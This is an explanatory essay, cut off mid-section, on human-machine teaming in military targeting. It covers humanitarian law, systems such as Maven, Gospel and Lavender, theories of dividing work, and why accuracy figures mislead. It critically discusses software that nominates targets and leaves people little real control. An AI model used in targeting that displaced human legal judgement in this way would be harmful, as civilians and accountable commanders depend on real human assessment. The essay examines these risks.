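# Human-machine teaming in military decisions: where machines outperform people and where human judgement about context is still needed

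## Who decides on the use of force, what the law asks, and where machines come in

In human-machine teaming, people and machines each do part of one task and depend on each other's output. Its most contested military use is targeting, which means choosing what or whom to attack, how and when. Software now sorts intelligence, proposes targets, ranks them and drafts plans of attack. Officers approve the attacks, and they and their states are accountable for the results under international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight.

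The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Frequently asked questions* on military AI places legal responsibility for the use of force on humans and never on machines, and governments have endorsed the same principle at the United Nations. The principle is easy to agree to because it leaves open how much of the work behind an approval a machine can do before the approval stops being a decision in any useful sense. The answer depends on who does what in the steps leading to an attack, and on what the law expects of each of them.

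### From an aim to an attack

Armed forces spread the decision to attack over a series of steps called the targeting cycle, which includes finding and checking targets. Doctrines divide the cycle differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, condenses several published versions into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the effect.

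In an invented case, an enemy keeps launching drones at a port. In the first phase, the commander sets the aim of stopping the launches within a month. The commander must follow rules of engagement, which Human Rights Watch (2026) describes as official directives on when, where, how and against whom forces may use force. These rules can be stricter than the law but never looser.

The second phase is mostly desk work. An analyst goes through satellite images, drone video and intercepted radio traffic, notices that trucks leave a warehouse on the edge of a town the night before each launch, and reports that the building probably stores drones. A targeteer, the specialist who turns such a finding into a proposal for attack, then compiles a file with the coordinates, how the walls are built, the warehouse's role in the enemy's drone supply, the bomb that would destroy it, and an estimate of civilian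 harm. The targeteer proposes a small bomb at one in the morning because a bakery shares the east wall and six people start work there at four.

A legal adviser reads the file and asks what evidence shows that the trucks carry drones and not flour, and how old the information about the bakery's hours is. The commander with authority over this class of target, not the adviser, then approves the attack, refuses it or sends the file back with questions.

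In the third phase an operator, here the pilot of an armed drone, watches the warehouse at ten to one and sees lights in the bakery and people carrying trays. The shift has started early because it is the eve of a holiday. The operator reports this and the commander suspends the strike. Two nights later the street is empty and the operator releases the bomb. In the fourth phase another analyst compares images from before and after the strike, judges whether the store is gone, checks what happened to the bakery, and reports the result to the people who set the aims and pick the next targets.

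In practice, Blanchard and Bruun note, the phases loop back on each other and sometimes run at the same time. Against a moving launcher, the whole sequence may have to fit into minutes, with two or three people doing all of these jobs. The human organisation still matters more than the diagram suggests. An analysis from Georgia Tech (2026) traces recent US operations in Venezuela and Iran to decades of trial and error in gathering intelligence, weighing options, coordinating forces and assessing damage. AI systems become part of this organisation, and its strengths and weaknesses affect how they are used. Human Rights Watch reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished "civilian environment teams", one of several mechanisms for limiting civilian harm. Losing such people changes how a targeting process checks the same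 software.

### What the law asks of them

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 (text hosted by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). The most basic rule is distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in hostilities (Article 51(3)).

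Under Article 52(2), an object is a lawful target only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A civilian warehouse can lose its protection if the enemy fills it with drones, but it regains that protection if the enemy clears them out for good, even if an old database entry still lists it as a target. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that an outdated intelligence map is the leading explanation for the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

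Article 50(1) requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt about whether the enemy is using an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Neither article defines doubt as a percentage. That caused less trouble when analysts wrote "probably", but once software gives every building or person a score, somebody has to choose the score at which doubt ends.

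Once the target has qualified as a military objective, the attack must also be proportionate. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test compares the harm the attacker could expect with the advantage the attacker anticipated, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation, and a reckless attack is not excused by a lucky outcome. Harm and advantage also have no common unit. The targeteer can estimate how many bakers the attack would harm, but the value of stopping this store of drones from reaching this port this month is a judgement about the campaign.

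Lawyers measure that judgement against a "reasonable commander". The cyber-law guide of CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, treats this standard as the objective element of the assessment, so the commander's own honest belief is not enough. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia similarly asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This test protects a commander who was careful but wrong, though not one who ignored available information. That information presumably includes a machine's recommendation and whatever the commander knew or could readily have learned about how often the machine is wrong.

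Article 57 on precautions in attack speaks most directly to the division of labour, because its duties attach to the work of planning, deciding and carrying out. It opens with "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must then:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective (57(2)(a)(i));
- choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm (57(2)(a)(ii)), as the targeteer did with the small bomb at one in the morning;
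- refrain from launching an attack if they expect disproportionate harm (57(2)(a)(iii)).

The forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive (57(2)(b)). This rule applies when the bakery lights come on. They must give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, and if several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The ICRC stresses that an attack on a military objective is lawful only if it satisfies both proportionality and precautions, so correctly identifying the warehouse does not by itself make an attack on it lawful.

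Some states have declared that certain precautions bind only commanders above a given level. IIHL (2021), from a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, instead holds that the duty is continuous and falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to act on it. On that reading, the drone pilot has a legal duty of their own at ten to one, within the limits of what a pilot may do. This broader reading fits the text better, since Article 57(2)(b) names no rank. It matters for teaming because software that takes away an operator's practical ability to check or stop an attack also removes one of the checks the law provides for.

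Treaties bind only the states that join them. As of June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it. Those states are still subject to customary international law, the rules that arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The ICRC's study of custom lists distinction (Rules 1 and 7), proportionality (Rule 14) and precautions in attack (Rules 15 to 21). Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, find that state practice establishes the proportionality rule in both wars between states and civil wars. The US and Israel accept the core of all three principles but dispute parts of the ICRC's wording.

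The United States has changed its position on whether to presume civilian status in cases of doubt. The Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual*, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, held that in customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The argument was that a presumption might reward fighters who hide among civilians, and so increase the danger to civilians overall. Under the 2023 edition, as reproduced in a companion Lieber Institute post, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. When the Department of Defense announced the change, it tied such decisions to good-faith assessments of the available information. How strong an indication must be to rebut the presumption remains a matter of judgement in both the manual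 and the treaty.

### Advice, autonomy and the loop

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system gives people information, predictions or recommendations for a decision that they formally make themselves. Neither needs AI. Some writers count the landmine as an autonomous weapon, and armies have used decision support for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always returns the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and their users often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues also question the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, when it sometimes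 weakens that role.

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems in two ways. Autonomous weapons act only in the third phase of the targeting cycle, while decision-support systems can be used in all four, though their use in setting the overall goals is still mostly aspirational. The systems also differ in how their errors cause harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes bakers for soldiers will attack them unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

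Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also differ in when the user makes the legal judgement. The user of an autonomous weapon judges distinction and proportionality before switching it on, and that judgement has to remain valid for as long as the weapon runs. The user of a decision-support system judges a particular target with the system's output in view, so it matters a great deal whether that person can challenge the output. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons. This plainly covers autonomous weapons, but less clearly covers software that only advises. The ICRC argues that states should review such software when it is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons.

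A second vocabulary describes where the person stands relative to the "loop" of sensing, selecting and striking:

- With a human *in* the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person gives the command for that attack.
- With a human *on* the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human *out of* the loop, nobody supervises the attack once the machine is active.

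Supervised machines are still autonomous weapons under the usual definition, since they can fire without the supervisor. The same weapon can also change category depending on its mode. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently and the crew is on the loop at best.

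These terms describe who is able to act, but not what that person knows or how long they have, so the line between advice and autonomy blurs. Suppose software had nominated the warehouse, and the only person involved was an operator who had a map pin, a score and half a minute to decide. A human would be in the loop, but that operator could not investigate the trucks, the bakery or the age of the map, so for practical purposes the software would have chosen the target. Blanchard and Bruun call such a system a de facto autonomous weapon. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, raise a similar concern based on the reported practice of the Israeli military since October 2023. They argue that systems regarded as harmless aids now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can exclude people from legally significant decisions.

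A short final approval does not by itself show that an attack was automated. In the invented case, the pilot also needed only seconds to release the bomb, but an analyst, a targeteer, a lawyer and a commander had already worked on that particular building. Human scrutiny of the target over the whole cycle matters more than the length of the final approval. A brief approval is alarming when software has also taken over the earlier steps, because the person approving the attack is then the first to examine the target. Engineering can also remove steps between a recommendation and an attack. Blanchard and Bruun report that in some experimental programmes, decision support connects directly to fire control and can point a weapon at the target for the user.

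### The systems in use in late 2026

Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that outsiders can rarely establish which technologies these systems contain or what part a system played in a given attack. Much of what follows comes from officials who favour the systems or from journalists' confidential sources.

The best documented is the US **Maven Smart System**. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision, software that detects objects in images. The company Palantir has since greatly expanded it. Klare describes the system, drawing on a March 2026 talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. It merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action, which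 are plans covering the direction of attack, the munitions and other details. Stanley said that Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems, and that a commander can go from target to strike package by clicking on a screen. In the warehouse example, Maven would put much of the analyst's and the targeteer's work on one display, along with the commander's options.

Maven added a language model, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024. According to Klare, users could then ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and have the system rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it could go through damage reports and draw up new lists. The arrangement broke down when Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes". According to *DOD poised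 to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a senior official said by September 2026 that Maven had moved to other models months earlier and that its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The model that drafts and ranks target lists can therefore change while Maven's name and interface stay the same, and users' experience with one model may not carry over to its replacement.

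Use of Maven is also growing fast. A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September, with the war against Iran in between (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Poland has signed a contract for it (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Many of these users are not involved in strikes. The Marines, for instance, now file routine situation reports through a Maven application. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects tools of this kind to help with nearly any military process that has to make sense of large and varied data.

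Israel's two best-known systems have a narrower function. **Gospel** (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends targets, mainly buildings and other structures, from pooled intelligence. A human still authorises each strike, but Blanchard and Bruun describe a process that reportedly leaves little friction between recommendation and attack. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 that **Lavender** marked individuals as potential targets by scoring Gaza's residents on how closely their data resembled those of known militants. The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and that analysts must verify each target independently. Gospel's recommendations raise the two-part test for objects in Article 52(2), whereas Lavender's scores raise the question of whether a person is a civilian, and Article 50(1)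 presumes that they are in case of doubt. A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a person already on a target list arrives at a given place.

Ukraine's **Delta** is closer to a shared map. Volunteers started it, and the defence ministry later took it over. It gathers reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people on the ground, and shows friendly and enemy positions on ordinary laptops and tablets. Units use it to plan and to pass targets to one another. Ukraine has added computer vision that marks vehicles in drone video. Delta mainly gets the same information to many people quickly, and the units reading the map still make most of the choices. They depend on the machine in a less obvious way, because a marker on the screen looks equally reliable whether it came from a drone crew a minute ago or an informant yesterday.

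## How work is divided between people and machines

Engineers call the division of tasks between people and machines *function allocation*, and they were debating it decades before Maven or Delta existed. Armed forces still use their theories, often without naming them. A defence ministry that promises software will handle the data while officers make the judgements is relying on an idea from a 1951 report on air traffic control.

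### Fitts's list

The psychologist Paul Fitts edited that report for a committee of the US National Research Council. It compares people with the machines of the day in eleven statements. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them. The committee thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. It thought machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once.

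Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. In the warehouse case, software would count the trucks every night for a month, and an analyst would work out what they were for. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted much the same rule in a 2018 concept note, whose guiding principle is to choose which tasks to automate based on what humans and machines each do best.

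Some of the entries are now out of date. Computers store and retrieve far more than people can, and machine learning is a kind of inductive reasoning. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could list face recognition and lip-reading among the tasks at which computers beat people under some conditions. But the committee had warned that it could not foresee what machines would do, and designers can revise the list.

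A more damaging objection is that the list treats human and machine strengths as fixed, as if a machine could take over a person's task without changing anything else. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized this idea as the "substitution myth" in 2002. They argued that automating a task changes the work that remains and creates new weaknesses, often unexpected ones. If software counts the trucks, the analyst stops watching the street every night and may never learn what an ordinary night there looks like.

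Fitts himself later called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou still defend the list, arguing that it captures how engineers divide work and that rival theories built around cooperation give no guidance on whether to automate a given function. Their argument seems fair, but it supports the list as a description of what designers do, which is less useful to an officer deciding what to hand over to a machine.

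### Stages and levels

Fitts's list gives each function entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, allow for degrees. They split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and let each stage have its own level of automation. The ten levels go back to a scale that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. In the version that the engineer Mary Cummings reprints in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014), they run as follows:

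- At level 1 the computer offers no help.
- At levels 2, 3 and 4 it offers all the options, a few of them, or only one.
- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action.
- At level 7 it acts and then informs the person.
- At levels 8 and 9 it informs the person only if asked, or only if its own program calls for it.
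- At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

The table below applies the model to one version of the warehouse strike. The level numbers are approximate because the scale describes decisions and only loosely fits information gathering.

| Stage | What the software does | What people do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collects and merges drone video, radar and intercepts, then displays the result | Set the search area and look at the merged picture | 7 |
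| Analysing information | Labels the warehouse a probable drone store and puts it on the map | Read the label and can check the evidence behind it | 7 |
| Deciding | Nothing | The commander, with legal advice, weighs the drones against the bakery and chooses whether, when and how to attack | 1 |
| Acting | Calculates the release point and drops the bomb once the pilot approves | The pilot watches the street, then approves or holds back | 5 |

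In this system, analysis is highly automated and the decision that follows is fully manual, so a single label such as "AI-enabled" or "human-controlled" describes the strike badly. The armed force could also change the level of automation at one stage without changing the others. If the software released the bomb unless the pilot vetoed it within ten seconds, the last stage would move to level 6 and the pilot would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

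High automation at an early stage can limit a later manual decision. The commander in the table decides freely, but mostly about buildings that the software has marked. If the software misses a second drone store or uses an old map, the commander may not discover the mistake when making the decision.

Even so, Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, argued for automating the early stages first at a 2023 panel summarised in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023). If software misidentifies an object in a satellite image, the people who use the information later have a chance to notice, but if it selects the action, fewer people can catch an error before it has consequences. Pavlin also said that picking out objects was much easier for the systems of the time than suggesting actions. That comparison is somewhat dated, since Maven now generates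 courses of action, but his point about catching errors still holds.

Some experimental evidence supports leaving the last stage to a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with full automation and with a split in which the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots made larger tracking errors under manual control than in either automated condition, and they responded faster to a monitoring task under the split than under full automation. These results measure control and alertness, so they don't show whether a pilot would notice that the computer had identified the wrong target.

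The main criticism of the levels is that they put automation and human control on one line, so more of one has to mean less of the other. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes this objection in a 2020 paper hosted by STS Roundtable, which also quotes Sheridan's surprise at how seriously people had taken the level descriptions. Cummings describes a case that shows the problem. When a US Airways jet lost its engines over New York in 2009, the captain decided to land on the Hudson River while the flight software trimmed the aircraft and calculated the best glide speed. The software did work that is hard for pilots, which left the captain freer to deal with the emergency. Rating each stage separately captures some of this but, like the loop terms, leaves out how much time and knowledge the person has.

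### Uncertainty and expertise

Cummings bases the choice on the kind of thinking a task requires and how uncertain the situation is. She extends a scheme by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who distinguished three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised and nearly automatic, such as holding an aircraft at a steady height. Rule-based behaviour follows a procedure, such as the checklist for an engine warning light. Knowledge-based behaviour uses a mental model of the situation to form a plan when procedures are not enough, as the captain did over New York. Cummings adds expertise, which people gain only by using their knowledge under widely varying and uncertain conditions. A pilot who has dealt with many system failures is more of an expert than one who has flown the same number of hours without any.

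The case for automation weakens as a task moves from skill towards expertise and as uncertainty grows. Skill-based tasks suit machines if a reliable sensor can measure the gap between the actual and the intended state, because the machine can then correct it repeatedly without tiring. Rule-based tasks also suit machines if the machine can identify which rule applies and the rule covers what matters. Cummings calls optimisation software "notoriously brittle" because it accounts for only the variables that its designers identified and could quantify, and no designer can list everything that might matter about, say, enemy movement. Chatham House's later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017), applies the scheme to war and finds that computers can outperform people in some skill- and rule-based tasks.

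In the warehouse case, keeping the drone on its circuit takes skill, and calculating how far the blast will reach mostly means following rules. Working out why the trucks leave at night takes knowledge. Realising that a holiday might bring the bakers in early takes something closer to expertise, or at least familiarity with the town. The strike can also shift without warning from following rules to needing knowledge or expertise. The pilot is following a procedure at a quarter to one, but it no longer fits when the bakery lights come on five minutes later.

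The scheme explains why "can a machine do this?" has no general answer, but it is hard to use as a rule for dividing work. The four kinds of behaviour have no sharp boundaries between them, as Cummings acknowledges, and the scheme includes no measure of uncertainty that a commander could use to decide when to take a task back. Its examples also date from 2014, when computer vision was far weaker than it is now.

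High uncertainty is a reason to involve an expert, but a person without relevant experience may add little. According to *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), uncertainty makes both humans and machines slower and less accurate. The usual argument for keeping a person involved is that experienced people can still reach a good-enough answer through rules of thumb and intuition. By Cummings's account, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope when ice caused false instrument readings in 2009, and the aircraft crashed.

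### The ironies of automation

Automation can make human experts scarcer. In a 1983 paper called *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they understand well enough to program and leave people the others, which tend to be rare and difficult. People also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Because the machine does the routine work, they get less practice, yet they have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong.

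People are bad at monitoring machines for long periods, and Cummings puts the limit of sustained attention at about 20 to 30 minutes. The committee behind Fitts's list had already urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown. It also expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their skill.

Suppose software has drafted a staff's target files for two years when the enemy learns to disguise its drone stores from the software. The staff must now build the files by hand, which the junior targeteers have never done. If Cummings is right that expertise comes from working through varied cases, drafting the routine files would also have started to build the juniors' expertise.

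Bainbridge's examples came largely from industrial plants and cockpits, so it is unclear how fast these skills fade in a targeting cell. Armed forces can slow the loss by having people do some of the work manually, though this gives up part of the speed they bought the software for. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person, might require the greatest investment in training. The argument does not provide a way to choose which tasks to automate.

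One response is to let the division of work change during the task. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, give a formula for how fast the machine's authority should rise or fall:

rate of change in authority = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

T is the person's trust in the machine, S is how far the two share a picture of the situation, σ is the uncertainty of the environment, and the k's are weights. The paper simulates a planned cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city that could also cut hospital data links. With its starting values, trust adds 0.18, the shared picture adds 0.0875, and uncertainty subtracts 0.0875. The last two cancel out, so the machine gains authority only because of trust, even though the paper describes the uncertainty as elevated.

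In the simulation, the machine's authority rose for about half an hour. Trust then collapsed faster than the oversight process could reduce the machine's role, and the machine abruptly lost its authority. This result follows from the equations and is not evidence of how real officers behave. It does show that Bainbridge's problem can persist even when the division of work is flexible, because a rule that returns tasks to people when conditions become uncertain does so when they have the least time to catch up.

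### Can the work be split cleanly?

Fitts, Parasuraman and colleagues, and Cummings all assume that a designer can separate the human part of a task from the machine part. Anna Rosalie Greipl, a legal researcher at the Geneva Academy, challenges that assumption in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024). She argues that people already design, train, operate and maintain the machine and interpret its output. Many of the problems that people attribute to the machine, such as unpredictability, also depend on the task, the surroundings, how long the system has been running and what its users understand. People often ask Greipl whether AI might comply with IHL better than humans do, but she thinks that question wrongly treats the human and the machine as rival decision-makers. She would ask instead how human decision-makers can best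 uphold the law when they interact with AI systems.

The influence also runs the other way, as she argues in *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). Her example is software that looks for threats in the way people walk. It may flag a civilian with a disability as a threat because the training data did not include the way that person moves. If the officer shares the same assumption about what normal movement looks like, the error will probably go unnoticed. This is a serious problem for any clean division of labour, because a human check is most useful when the human and the machine make different mistakes, and people who built, chose or grew used to a system may share its blind spots.

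Bode describes the result as *distributed agency*, meaning that the capacity to make choices and act arises from the interaction between people and machines rather than from either alone. Suppose software ranks the warehouse third among forty buildings. The analyst studies it because of that ranking, the targeteer builds a file because the analyst has studied it, and the commander approves the file because it looks thorough. People made every formal choice, but without the ranking they might never have looked at that building. Bode places such arrangements on a spectrum according to how much influence people and machines can each have. Machine influence grows when people have too much data or too little time, or when they tend to defer to the machine's output, which is known as automation bias. Real operations link many people and systems, so these shifts can add up.

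This describes how targeting works more convincingly than a two-column list does. But it does not identify who must answer for the warehouse strike, and the law requires someone who can. IHL mainly addresses states, but Greipl reports that specialists widely assume the planners and deciders in Article 57 are people. Bode likewise accepts that legal concepts and institutions need human addressees. An investigator has to be able to ask a particular commander what they knew about the bakery. Drawing on the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, Bode also warns that this person can become a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame for a decision they had little power to shape. This risk is a reason to give the named person real influence over the decision.

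Commanders also still have to choose which tasks to give to machines, and the critics' own proposals help them do so. Greipl cites an expert report, to which she contributed, that suggests restricting decision-support systems to certain tasks or contexts and slowing the process at points where the law requires human assessment. Bode thinks a large machine role is less troubling in data processing than in nominating targets. Both ideas divide work between people and machines, even if the critics distrust the old way of dividing it. Commanders also still need to compare performance, but a contest between analyst and machine would not tell them whether to let software nominate targets. For that, they need to know how the targeting team performs with and without the software.

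Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies military human-machine teaming at the Dutch research organisation TNO, suggested at the panel Woodcock summarises that software may calculate the safety of the troops or the chance that a mission succeeds, but a person must make the trade-off between them. A commander could work with that division if they can see what the calculation leaves out. If an estimate of civilian harm assumes that a bakery is empty, for example, that assumption partly determines the trade-off before the commander considers it.

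## What makes a problem tightly defined, and why accuracy depends on it

Before handing a task to software, a commander needs to know whether the software will perform as well in use as it did in tests. It is most likely to do so when the task is a tightly defined problem, meaning that the problem has fixed categories, an agreed right answer, many representative examples, quick feedback, and conditions of use close to those of the tests.

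*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives a similar list. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were often right. They agreed that an algorithm needs a trustworthy list of variables, a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, and little risk that changing conditions will make it obsolete. People need rapid and unequivocal feedback to develop real skill.

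### The five conditions

Tracking an incoming missile meets most of these conditions, but judging whether someone is taking a direct part in hostilities, and so has lost their protection as a civilian, meets almost none of them.

| Condition | Tracking an incoming missile | Judging whether a man is taking part in hostilities |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories | Position, speed and predicted point of impact | A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a guard or a farmer protecting his animals |
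| Agreed right answer | The missile lands where the software predicted or it does not | Informed people can disagree even when they have the same facts |
| Representative examples | Test firings and simulations follow the same physics as an attack | Few past cases have a confirmed answer, and many come from other places and wars |
| Quick feedback | Arrives within minutes | May never arrive, especially if the man is dead |
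| Stable conditions | Gravity and drag stay the same, though the enemy may change the missile | Dress, customs and enemy tactics vary between towns and over time |

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces held their fire against six missiles because of where they expected them to land, as Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The point of impact shows whether such a prediction was right. Legal judgements often can't be checked in this way. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether legal and moral experts and military officers agreed on when civilian harm would be disproportionate. Both groups understood the principle and responded to the relevant facts, but their judgements did not converge to a reasonable degree. Software that matched one officer's answers would therefore often contradict another's.

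A large training set can also be less representative than its size suggests. The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises an algorithm that learned from more than 800,000 image frames. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, calculate that these would fill less than ten hours of video. Engineers may have chosen the frames carefully, but the total doesn't show how many kinds of weather, terrain or vehicle they cover.

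Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his hunches come true. An armed force could fool itself in a similar way if it recorded every man killed in a strike as a fighter, because its software would then seem to improve with each attack.

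People also need regular patterns and good feedback, so they will not necessarily do better than machines at a task that fails these conditions. A 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein cite found real expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. Simple algorithms often beat experts in noisy settings because they apply weak clues consistently, though the algorithms are still often wrong. Commanders can therefore use the conditions to judge how far to trust a measured accuracy, but they need separate evidence to compare machines with people.

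### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose an armed force searches an area containing 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. Its detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 198 ordinary vehicles that the detector flags are *false positives*, and the five launchers that it misses are *false negatives*. The detector classifies 9,797 vehicles correctly, so its overall accuracy is about 98%. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is 95 out of 293, or 32%. An officer who treated every flag as a launcher would be wrong roughly two times out of three.

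Overall accuracy hides this problem because nearly all the vehicles are ordinary. Software that never flagged anything would classify 99% of the vehicles correctly but find no launchers.

Precision depends on how common the target is, as well as on the detector:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the share of vehicles that are launchers (the base rate), d is the share of launchers that the detector finds, and f is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate). If half the vehicles were launchers, the same detector would have a precision of about 98%. A developer who tested it on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles could truthfully report that figure, but precision in the field would still be 32%. To reach 90% in the field without missing more launchers, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

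The Patriot air-defence system faced an even more lopsided mix in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. It judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But Patriot units also fired at coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members, after misclassifying an aircraft as an attacking missile. The roughly 60 units deployed could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could be fatal. The Board also blamed weak communication between units and the poor performance of the system used to identify friendly aircraft. Tracking a missile is a tightly defined task, but a correct track is of little use if the object is a friendly jet. Such misidentification still happens. *U.S. military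 explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es in March 2026, though it is unclear whether automation contributed.

Lowering the threshold, the score at which the detector flags an object, catches more launchers but produces more false positives. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, and the detector's test results can't show whether missing a launcher is worse than hitting a bus.

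A threshold is also of little use to an officer in doubt about a target unless the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the objects scored at 90% are what the software says they are. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental US Air Force program whose scores were badly calibrated. Its developers had supplied data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When another sensor looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence score was 90%.

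### When conditions change

The change of sensor angle is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to build and test a system and the data that it meets in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds, three of which matter in the launcher example:

- In a *covariate shift*, the inputs look different, as when snow covers the vehicles.
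- In a *label shift*, the mix of categories changes. If launchers fell from one vehicle in 100 to one in 1,000, the detector's error rates would stay the same but its precision would drop below 5%.
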